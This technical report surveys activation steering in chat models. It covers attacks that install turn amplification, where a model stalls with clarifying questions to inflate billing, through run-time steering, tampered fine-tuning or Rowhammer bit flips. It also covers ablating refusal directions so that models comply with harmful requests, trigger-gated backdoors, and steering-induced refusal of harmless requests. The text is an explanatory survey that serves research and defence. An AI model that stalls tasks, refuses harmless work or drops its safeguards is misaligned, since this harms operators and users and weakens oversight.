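# Universal activation directions in instruction-tuned language models, and their installation by fine-tuning or memory corruption

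## Activations, directions and the ways a model can be altered

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them, step by step, into a prediction of what comes next. The lists it computes along the way are called activations. Researchers have found that adding one fixed list of numbers to a chat model's activations while it runs can change the model's behaviour in the same way whatever the user asks. One such list makes a model refuse harmless requests, and another makes it keep asking clarifying questions instead of answering. A universal activation direction is a fixed list that has the same effect across many prompts when added to the activations.

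The same behaviour can also be built into the model's weights, the stored numbers that training produces, so nobody has to add anything while the model runs. Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026) showed this for the clarifying questions in *Asking Forever*. They call the behaviour turn amplification. The model prolongs a conversation without completing the task, mostly by asking for clarification, and the operator pays for the computing behind every extra turn. They produced it in four open models of 3 to 22 billion parameters by adding directions at run time. In two of the four, they also produced it by fine-tuning and, more weakly, by flipping 25 bits of the stored weights.

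### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector by itself. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write a layer's work on a vector x as two steps, leaving out details such as normalisation:

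x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Each step computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, as the plus signs show, rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Someone who adds a vector to the stream from outside the model is therefore doing the same thing a layer does, and every later layer receives the addition as part of its normal input.

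After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes new activations for each prompt, so they last only as long as this process does. The weights stay the same after training until someone changes the file that stores them or the copy loaded in memory.

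After its initial training, a transformer only continues text. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests and suitable responses so that it learns to answer. Developers wrap each request in a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. This stage usually includes safety training, which makes chat models tend to refuse harmful requests.

### Adding a direction and removing it

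Write h for the activation of one token at one layer, and r for a direction, here a vector of length one. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h becomes h + a·r

The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the opposite way. Ablation removes whatever part of h already lies along r:

h becomes h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. Because r has length one, this sum is the signed length of h's component along r.

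As a three-dimensional example, suppose h = (2, 1, 0) and r = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Adding 5r, which is (0, 3, 4), gives (2, 4, 4). Ablation instead subtracts the component of h along r. Since h·r = 0.6, that component is 0.6r, or (0, 0.36, 0.48), and subtracting it leaves (2, 0.64, −0.48). This vector has no component along r, since its dot product with r is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0.

Steering preserves the difference between two prompts' activations along r, while ablation removes it. Suppose another prompt produces the activation (−1, 0, 2), whose component along r is 1.6. Steering with 5r raises the first activation's component from 0.6 to 5.6 and the second's from 1.6 to 6.6, so they still differ by 1. Ablation sets both components to zero, which removes any information they carried.

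The formulas do not specify which layers and tokens to change, and practice varies. Arditi and colleagues add their direction at a single layer but ablate it at every layer, so that later layers cannot reintroduce the component. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, steers only at the last token of the prompt. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) steer models that call software tools, and choose the strength *a* on separate data so that the intervention preserves legitimate tool use.

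The two common methods for finding r are difference-in-means and optimisation. Difference-in-means takes the average activations on one set of prompts and subtracts the average on a contrasting set. Optimisation learns a vector by gradient descent so that adding it makes example responses more likely.

### Universal across prompts, within one model

In this report, a direction is universal if adding it shifts one model's behaviour the same way across many prompts, including prompts not used to find it. Researchers measure how universal a direction is as a rate or an average over a test set, so a universal direction can still fail on some prompts.

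Directions of this kind recur across models, but "universal" does not mean that the models share the same numerical values. Coalson and colleagues learn a separate set of vectors for each of their four models, and Arditi and colleagues extract a separate direction for each of 13 chat models.

Elhage and colleagues give the underlying reason, which is that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes. If someone rotated it and adjusted every matrix that interacts with it to match, the activations would have new coordinates but the model would behave exactly as before. Nothing therefore makes two separately trained models use the same axes, and models of different sizes often have different numbers of axes.

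A direction must therefore be translated before it can be used in another model. Bonás and colleagues feed the same harmless inputs to a smaller model and a larger one, record both models' activations, and fit a linear map between them. The map then converts a direction from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for example, into one for the 70-billion-parameter version. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) also describes steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with vectors mapped from much smaller Llamas. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found that steering vectors trained to improve reasoning transferred to other models of the same family.

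The case for universal directions is weaker between model families, and Syed's experiment shows how a large effect can mislead. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code, and they began to put code into answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting a model's own difference-in-means direction reduced the number of affected answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the models, subtracting random directions of the same length had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the particular direction mattered. The result for the fourth, Gemma, was borderline. The reduction also held on 12 prompts that Syed had kept out of the search.

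Tests with directions mapped in from another model family are poor evidence that the families share a direction. The mapped directions cut the affected answers by 13 to 46 in six of the twelve pairings, but in all six a random or orthogonal direction of the same length had at least half the effect. Pushing the receiving model's activations in almost any direction seems to have disrupted the habit.

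### Low-rank changes to the weights

Steering leaves the weights alone. Fine-tuning changes them, and a popular cheap way of doing it is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A weight matrix W multiplies an incoming vector x to give Wx. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product joins it:

W becomes W + BA, so the output becomes Wx + BAx

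The number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A, caps the rank of the change. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank one, B is a single column and A a single row, and together they hold 8,192 numbers. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288.

Although LoRA makes only a small change to the model, it is a good substitute for full fine-tuning in most chat-style training. In the experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but fell behind when the data exceeded what the added matrices could store. Even a rank-one LoRA on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B still has about 3 million trainable numbers.

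After training, a developer can distribute B and A as a separate file, called an adapter, or add their product to W and store the sum. The merged model has the same shape as the original and runs at the same speed because it requires no extra computation.

Rank limits how the change can respond to the input. As *SOS-LoRA* (2026) spells out, the added term depends on x only through the projection that A computes, so two inputs with the same projection get exactly the same addition. At rank one that projection is a single number. Call the column b and the row c, and the output becomes

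Wx + (c·x)b

The change lies along b for every prompt, and the input determines only its size and sign. Where the matrix writes into the residual stream, this amounts to steering along b with a strength that varies from token to token. A real LoRA usually alters many matrices, each with its own b and c, so their combined effect on the model can be more complicated than the effect of altering any one of them.

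### Unconditional shifts and trigger-gated backdoors

Suppose b is the direction r from the earlier example and c·x is near 5 for almost every token. The altered matrix then adds roughly 5r to its output for almost every token. This is an unconditional shift, an installed change of behaviour that shows on ordinary prompts. Now suppose c·x stays near zero until a chosen phrase appears, then jumps to 5. This is a trigger-gated backdoor, in which the installed behaviour appears only when the phrase is present. Ordinary test conversations can expose an unconditional shift, but they won't reveal a backdoor unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

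Training might not produce the constant version, because BA has no constant term and c·x can be steady only if the inputs have something in common. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what LoRA adds in practice in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several narrow tasks, using rank-64 adapters on a single layer. They then collected the vectors that each adapter added at 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. A rank-64 adapter can add vectors in up to 64 independent directions, but almost every pair had a cosine similarity (a measure of whether two vectors point the same way) close to 1 in absolute value, which means the vectors lay along nearly the same line.

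That does not establish whether the amount was also constant. Wang and colleagues then extracted one fixed vector from the adapter and used it alone. In a task about an unnamed mathematical function, the vector reproduced much of the fine-tuned behaviour, though less consistently than the adapter did. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends the analysis to two more behaviours, writing insecure code and playing a conversational game. But a constant vector does not reproduce everything LoRA can do. In the mathematical reasoning experiments of *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), single vectors came close to full fine-tuning, and LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps.

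Adding a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour, as one of Wang and colleagues' tasks shows. The model had to make risky choices when a trigger was in the prompt and safe choices otherwise. A single trained vector, added at the last token whether or not the trigger was present, gave close to 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. Since the vector never changed, the rest of the network must have supplied the condition. Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the vector alters the last token's attention queries, so that the token draws information from the trigger when it is present. In support of this, the trigger lost its effect when they restored the original model's queries at that token. "Unconditional" and "trigger-gated" are therefore best used to describe behaviour, because a weight change that adds the same vector to every prompt may still hide a trigger.

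### Three points of access

Coalson and colleagues describe three kinds of attacker, according to where each one can reach the model.

| Who | What they change | Access they need | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever runs the model | Activations | Continuing, to steer at each turn | While the steering continues |
| Whoever supplies its weights | The weight file, or an adapter | Once, before deployment | Until the operator replaces the file |
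| Whoever can disturb its memory | Bits of the loaded weights | Once, while the model is loaded | Until the operator reloads the model |

The party running the model might be a contractor that hosts it or sells access to it and wants, for example, to inflate the usage it bills for. A supplier could publish a tampered model on a public platform for others to download. The memory attacker shares hardware with the victim, as cloud customers do, and exploits a fault in memory chips called Rowhammer. Repeatedly accessing one row of memory can flip bits in nearby rows.

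All three need white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and activations. Anyone can study the weights of an openly published model, so the hard part is getting an altered version to users. Most outsiders don't have this access to a closed model. None of the three requires control over what users type, unlike earlier attacks that raise running costs through specially written prompts.

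Only the party running the model adds a direction. In the other two cases, fine-tuning and memory corruption, Coalson and colleagues alter the weights so that the example responses become more likely without an added vector. The resulting conversations look similar, but that alone does not establish that the altered weights shift the activations along the same direction.

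## Directions found by comparing prompts: the case of refusal

Researchers have tested difference-in-means most thoroughly on refusal. The behaviour suits the method because it is easy to collect both prompts that a chat model refuses and prompts that it answers. Refusals are also easy to recognise, because each model tends to begin them with the same few phrases.

### Comparing averages and testing the result

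Pick one layer and one token position, and let h(p) be the activation there when the model processes prompt p. With n harmful prompts and m harmless ones, the difference-in-means vector is

r = (1/n) · Σ h(harmful p) − (1/m) · Σ h(harmless p)

If the activations average (4, 1, 2) on the harmful prompts and (1, 1, 2) on the harmless ones, then r is (3, 0, 0). Features equally common in both sets cancel out, but any other difference between the sets remains, including differences unrelated to refusal. If most of the harmful prompts ended in a question mark and most of the harmless ones in a full stop, r would partly encode punctuation.

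The subtraction only finds a difference between two sets of prompts, so two experiments on new prompts test whether that difference affects the model's behaviour. In the removal test, researchers ablate r while the model processes harmful requests and count how often it still refuses. In the addition test, they add r while the model processes harmless requests and count how often it starts to refuse. A vector can pass only one of these tests. Removing a vector might stop refusals only because it damages the model in general, and adding one might force refusals through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

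These experiments grew out of work published in 2023. Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which changes a model's output by adding a vector to its activations at run time, without training. Zou and colleagues used contrasting prompts to find directions for concepts such as honesty, an approach they called representation engineering. With contrastive activation addition, Panickssery and colleagues applied the idea to refusal and to traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Arditi and colleagues note that the refusal vector worked when the model answered multiple-choice questions, but not when it wrote at length.

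### One direction in each of 13 models

Arditi and colleagues made both tests work on free-form answers. They took 128 harmful instructions from published safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer for each template token after the user's instruction, where the model has processed the whole request but not yet begun its answer. They then used another 32 prompts of each kind to choose one vector per model, looking for strong results in both tests and little other change. The published refusal direction for each model is therefore the best of many candidates. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidates had side effects too large for them to be useful.

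The 13 chat models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench. With the direction ablated, they refused far less often and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse ordinary requests from Alpaca. In one example from Arditi and colleagues, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

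They scored each answer twice, once by searching for stock refusal phrases and once with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The two scores can disagree. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, Llama 3 70B with its refusal direction removed explained that none exists. That answer is neither a refusal nor harmful, so a fall in refusals overstates the rise in harmful answers.

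Arditi and colleagues showed that editing a model's weights can reproduce the ablation exactly, with no intervention at run time. They tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench. The edited Qwen models complied with 78 to 84% of the requests, up from 7 to 10% for the originals. The edited Llama 2 models complied with only 4 to 23% under their default system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation), but with 61 to 80% when there was no system prompt. Giving the Llama 2 system prompt to two of the Qwen models barely changed their results, so its wording does not explain the gap.

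The edit lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics by less than 1% on average. The largest drop was in Qwen 7B, from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues think the TruthfulQA drop may come from the loss of refusal itself, because many of the questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss.

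This is strong evidence that a single vector can control refusal in models of many sizes. Arditi and colleagues do not claim that it is the only such vector, and they leave open what it represents, suggesting that it could be "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. Later work has examined both questions.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for refusal directions by gradient descent, as Coalson and colleagues later did for turn amplification, instead of by subtraction. They turned the two tests into training goals, so that adding more of the vector would make refusal steadily more likely and ablating it would make the model answer harmful requests. A third goal penalised any change that ablation made to answers on harmless prompts. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating the resulting directions removed refusal about as well as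 ablating the difference-in-means directions, and lowered TruthfulQA performance by 40% less on average.

They then trained several vectors at once, b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to one another, and required every mixture of them to control refusal too. The allowed mixtures are

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

This region is a cone. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them, so it contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). If every direction in such a cone controls refusal, there are infinitely many refusal directions.

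Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. However, the weakest directions in a cone got worse as its dimension rose, and in small models this began at lower dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, the gains stopped at four dimensions.

The vectors in a cone might still all act on one mechanism, even if they are at right angles to each other. Ablating b₁ does not change an activation's component along b₂ at that point in the network, but later layers compute new vectors from the altered activation, and those may contain less of b₂. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this on 128 harmful instructions. When they ablated either the difference-in-means direction or a trained refusal direction at right angles to it, the other became weaker in later layers.

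They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, under which ablating either direction must leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. They trained new directions to approach this standard and found several that weakened refusal much more than random vectors did, although each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together had a greater effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone. Ablating difference-in-means vectors from several layers together did not, so the independent directions probably act on partly separate mechanisms.

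The number of refusal mechanisms remains uncertain. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all of their directions towards the same example answers, which they had generated by intervening with the difference-in-means direction. Some of the similarity in the directions' effects therefore results from this training setup. They also note that refusal may depend on other regions that their search missed.

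### Harmfulness and refusal

The two sets of prompts used to find the refusal direction differ both in whether they are harmful and in whether the model refuses them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated these differences by examining the model's mistakes, which were the harmful requests it answered and the harmless ones it refused. The activations for an answered harmful request should resemble those for other harmful requests if they encode harmfulness, or those for other answered requests if they encode refusal.

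The mistakes grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, but at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template had marked the start of the model's turn, they grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at each position. Adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models refuse harmless requests, yet in Llama 2 the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

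Both directions cause refusals, so Zhao and colleagues ran a further experiment to test whether they do different things. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the correct answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

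The change to "Certainly" is good evidence, because a vector that merely encouraged refusal would have favoured "No". The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence. When Zhao and colleagues added the refusal direction to a harmful request, the model's answer also became "No", which suggests that the direction promotes words of refusal whatever the question. The model's assessment of the cake request may have stayed the same, but this test cannot confirm it.

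A different comparison also suggests that the standard direction is a mixture. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed this direction in Gemma 2 9B by contrasting refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. They then contrasted refused and answered prompts while holding harmfulness fixed. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity to the standard one of about 0.10 when all the prompts were harmless and 0.47 when all were harmful, though the harmless-prompt direction also varied more from sample to sample. Most of what the standard contrast captures in this model therefore seems to involve harmfulness, or something that accompanies it, and not refusal alone.

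The harmfulness direction has a version of the punctuation problem, because an activation at the last token of an instruction carries information about what that token is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how much of the variation along the harmfulness direction came from the identity of the final token in models from 75 pretraining runs. The token explained the readings in 71 of the runs, so the study stopped using the harmfulness direction as a comparison for refusal. Some signal survived a correction for the final token, since readings from identically trained pairs of models still agreed about as well as they did for the refusal direction. The result does not overturn Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments, which used different models and measured answers, but anyone who measures harmfulness at that token should first check that the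 prompt sets end in the same way.

*HARC* (2026) builds on this distinction with a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together. The method is based on the theory that jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, work by suppressing these directions.

### Eleven kinds of refusal and one trade-off

A model may decline a request because it is unsafe, or because the model lacks the ability or information to fulfill it. Joad and colleagues collected prompts for 11 kinds of non-compliance from four existing benchmarks. Some prompts concerned hate speech, help with crimes or unqualified professional advice. Others were incomplete, had no determinate answer, or treated the model as a person with a body. One set covered over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each kind, they computed a difference-in-means direction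 from 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 harmless ones.

In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a direction from fresh prompts of the same kind, the two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.96 or higher, so sampling noise cannot explain the differences between kinds. The safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities. The prompts for each kind also differ in subject and style, so part of the difference between directions may reflect the topic of the request rather than the type of refusal.

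The directions had much more similar effects when Joad and colleagues used them for steering. Their test set held 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each. No direction both raised refusals of the harmful prompts and lowered refusals of the harmless ones, as it would have if it had sharpened the model's discrimination. Adding the crime direction to Gemma brought both refusal rates to 100%, and adding the direction for requests that treat the model as a person brought them to 100% and 97%. Overall accuracy stayed near 50%, as it must when a model refuses nearly every prompt and only half are harmful.

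That ceiling weakens the comparison, since any two vectors that make a model refuse every prompt will look identical. The results at lower strengths are more informative. Refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts also rose together at those strengths, although some of the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. In Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests barely changed either rate.

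The choice of direction did change the wording of the refusals. Joad and colleagues had a language model sort the steered refusals by the reason given. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals cited its limits as a machine. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% cited an unclear request, and with most of the safety directions, the refusals usually cited harm or the law. The pattern was less clear in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, where several directions unrelated to safety also produced mostly safety-based refusals.

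Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to explain the combination. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. These features are often easier to interpret than the activation itself. Some refusal features were active across many of the 11 kinds, while more appeared in only one or a few. Steering with the features most associated with refusal raised both refusal rates again, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

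An invented example shows why different directions can share an effect. Let the first coordinate stand for a shared refusal feature, the second for talk of harm, and the third for confusion about the request. The safety direction is (1, 1, 0) and the direction for incomplete requests is (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues measured. Adding either direction raises the shared coordinate by the same amount, so the model refuses equally often, but it gives different reasons because the other coordinates differ.

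The example also predicts what happens when a direction is ablated. If an incomplete request has the activation (1, 0, 1), ablating the safety direction leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which still contains half of the shared feature. Ablating the average of the two directions, (1, 0.5, 0.5), leaves (0, −0.5, 0.5), which contains none of it. Joad and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared the 11 single directions with one built from a mixture of all the kinds. The figures are the percentages of normally refused harmful prompts that the model no longer refused after ablation.

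| Model | Single directions, range | Single directions, median | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–14% | 1% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14–39% | 20% | 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 1–74% | 7% | 87% |

Another of their results fits poorly with this table. They report that ablating a safety direction sharply reduced safety-related refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50% in the categories unrelated to safety. In the pooled test, however, ablating their general safety direction changed at most 14% of refusals. The shared feature is still the best available explanation for why steering looks so uniform, but the evidence comes from only three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and, for the autoencoder analysis, from one token position in two of them.

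### Reliability from prompt to prompt

The average effect of steering can hide prompts on which it does nothing or backfires. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, published in 2024, measured the effect on each prompt across many behaviours. In many of the datasets, steering pushed the model away from the target behaviour on almost half of the prompts. Part of the reason was that the prompts offered two answers labelled A and B, and on some datasets the effect of steering depended heavily on which label went with the target behaviour.

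Later measurements gave similar results. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared vectors computed from prompts written in several ways. Each vector moved the model the intended way on average but moved 29 to 43% of test prompts the opposite way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the share of prompts moved the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. On the six least steerable datasets, even the average effect was negative for some types of prompt.

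The 2025 study also found a way to predict which vectors would work. When prompts come in matched pairs, the difference-in-means vector is the average of the differences within each pair. This average represents all the differences if they point roughly the same way, but may represent none of them if they point in many directions. The cosine similarity among the differences, which a developer can calculate before steering, predicted both the size of the steering effect and the share of prompts that steering moved the wrong way.

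These studies measured shifts in the model's preference between fixed answers, so the preference can shift the wrong way on a prompt without any visible change in what the model writes. Refusal also seems to be an easier case than most of the behaviours they covered, but context still matters. When Arditi and colleagues tried 12 system prompts with their edited Llama 2 7B, it complied with 30% of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of 23 points. For the edited Qwen 7B, the average was 77% and the standard deviation was 6 points.

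The format of a question can also change how strongly the direction appears in an unmodified model's activations. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security as open questions. For the questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused in open form, the activations had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. When the same questions included answer options, the similarity was 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts, and the model almost never refused. In Qwen3 8B, the difference had the same sign but was too small and noisy to be strong evidence. A direction measured on one format may therefore be a poor guide to another, even in the same model.

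### Random directions as a control

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, found that adding random vectors can also weaken refusal. A drop in refusals after steering therefore does not by itself show that the chosen direction is related to refusal, because a random vector of the same length might have the same effect. A proper control repeats the experiment with many random vectors of the same length at the same layer, and only the effect beyond theirs counts as evidence about the direction. Syed's directions mapped between model families were poor evidence by this standard.

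A random direction is a weaker control for ablation than for steering. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about one sixty-fourth of the activation's length, so removing it changes almost nothing. Activations on harmful prompts have a much larger component along a refusal direction. A stricter test would remove an unrelated direction along which the activations have a similarly large component.

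The addition test is less vulnerable to this problem, because general disruption can easily break a behaviour but is unlikely to produce fluent refusals of harmless requests. Induced refusals such as the yoga example are therefore stronger evidence of a specific effect than the loss of refusal alone.

### Steered activations and real prompts

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that demonstrations of this kind, often cited as evidence that safety training is fragile, show little about what users can achieve by typing. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a model with a limited context can receive only a finite number of prompts. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position. Prompts can therefore reach only isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of these points would land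 exactly on another only by coincidence.

Mishra and colleagues prove that, for models with randomly initialised weights, the probability of such a coincidence is zero, and they argue that ordinary training preserves this. The proof covers difference-in-means vectors as well as random ones. Someone could construct a vector that matches another prompt's activation at one token, but the match would almost surely fail at the next. Mishra and colleagues also searched three open models for prompts that reproduce steered activations, using both long prompts full of examples and a method that recovers a prompt from its activations, and found none.

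The paper is right that successful steering, which requires white-box access, does not by itself prove that some prompt would have the same effect on a closed model. But its theorem is weaker than it may appear, because it concerns only exact equality of internal states and would hold even for a vector too small to change a single word of the output. It also leaves open whether some prompt could produce the same behaviour from a different internal state, and successful jailbreaks show that prompts can defeat refusal. The experiments are more informative than the proof about how far steering takes a model from its normal range.

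### Causal influence and normal use

Mishra and colleagues compare steering to a brain implant that moves a muscle by outside stimulation. The movement proves that the muscle responds to the signal, but not that ordinary movements begin with that signal. Similarly, the addition test shows that a model's later layers produce a refusal when a direction is added. The removal test shows that refusal depends on something the ablation disturbs, but neither test shows how an unmodified model comes to refuse.

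To test whether a model normally uses the refusal direction, researchers have to measure the direction in unmodified models. Arditi and colleagues did this in Qwen 1.8B using an adversarial suffix, a string of seemingly meaningless text that stops a model from refusing when added to the end of a harmful request. Across 128 harmful requests, the suffix reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. This fits the view that the model normally uses the direction, though the evidence comes from one suffix and one small model. Epifantsev and colleagues' results on multiple-choice questions also support this view, since refusals and the direction's expression fell together.

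Neither observation shows that refusal depends on this direction alone. Wollschläger and colleagues found that changes to the prompt could also suppress one of their representationally independent directions, and that the model then complied with 36% of harmful requests. Prompts can therefore act on more than one refusal direction, so a defence that monitors only the difference-in-means direction could miss a loss of refusal along another.

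## Directions found by training: clarifying questions and leaked personal data

Difference-in-means needs two contrasting sets of prompts, which are easy to collect for refusal, but some behaviours are too rare for this method. Chat models hardly ever keep asking questions instead of answering, and language models seldom print private phone numbers from their training data. Two studies from February 2026, which share two authors, used gradient descent to learn directions for such behaviours. Coalson and colleagues studied clarifying questions, and Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) studied leaks of personal data in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*.

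### When a model rarely shows the behaviour

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, measured how often chat models ask clarifying questions. They wrote two vaguer versions of each of 250 complete queries that people had sent to a commercial assistant, leaving out part of the information. They then tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model asked a question about at most 11% of the vague queries.

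An invented example shows what this does to difference-in-means. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 10 when the model is about to ask a question, the second is 3 when the prompt is vague, and each is otherwise 0. The model asks about 5% of vague prompts and never about complete ones. Subtracting the average activation for complete prompts from the average for vague ones gives (0.5, 3). Its cosine similarity with the asking direction, (1, 0), is only 0.16, so the vector mostly encodes vagueness. If the model asked about every vague prompt, the difference would be (10, 3) and the similarity would be 0.96.

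Coalson and colleagues base their rejection of difference-in-means on this argument rather than on an experiment. Their results weaken the argument a little. When instructed in a system message to ask questions, Mistral-22B kept asking them for most of the conversation, so for that model at least, they could have collected examples of the behaviour to contrast with ordinary answers.

Marchyok and colleagues tried a contrastive method on personal data. They also give a second reason to expect difficulty. Even when a model produces someone's phone number, the number was usually not its most likely output, so the activations mostly encode other things. For each of 400 items of personal data in text a model had generated, they found one context in which the model was confident of the item and another in which it was not. They subtracted the second activation from the first and added the difference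 back in the low-confidence context. Most of the changes in the item's likelihood were close to zero, and in nearly half of the cases the item became less likely. However, they tested 400 separate directions, and an average over many noisy differences can work even when the individual differences do not.

The difficulty is getting examples, not privacy itself. *SALT* (2025) uses ordinary difference-in-means to keep private information out of a model's written reasoning. It can use this method because it has examples of reasoning that leaks private information and reasoning that doesn't, and can average the activations for each.

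### Learning a direction from example replies

An optimised direction starts from the output. Researchers supply example replies that show the behaviour, freeze the model's weights, and adjust a vector v until adding it makes those replies more likely. The model never has to produce such a reply unaided. Training minimises

L(v) = − Σ log P(next token of the example reply | conversation so far, with v added)

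where the sum runs over the tokens of the reply. Take a reply of three tokens to which the unsteered model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. Their product is 0.01, so the loss is about 4.6. If adding v changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the product is 0.1 and the loss falls to 2.3. Gradient descent finds small changes to v that lower the loss, and repeats this over many replies, so that v has to help with all of them at once.

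Both studies take this approach from earlier work, including the refusal experiments of Wollschläger and colleagues, but leave out its training goals for ablation and side effects. Coalson and colleagues trained the vectors only for the addition test, so a low loss doesn't show that a model relies on them when it produces clarifying questions without steering, or that removing them would prevent those questions.

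Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrote the example replies by playing both sides of ten-turn dialogues that began with requests from Alpaca, the general instruction dataset. It played a cooperative user and an assistant that stayed friendly and on topic but never finished the task. The objective rewards everything these replies have in common, including their tone and length as well as the questions.

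An optimised direction depends on the training examples as well as on the model it steers, and changing which model wrote the dialogues made a large difference. When the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 wrote them instead, the vectors for Qwen2.5-3B had only 34 to 53% of the original effect. Dialogues by the 1.5-billion-parameter version led to more turns than the originals did, but fewer tokens. Coalson and colleagues suggest that some of the smaller models followed the instructions unreliably.

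### Measuring how long a conversation lasts

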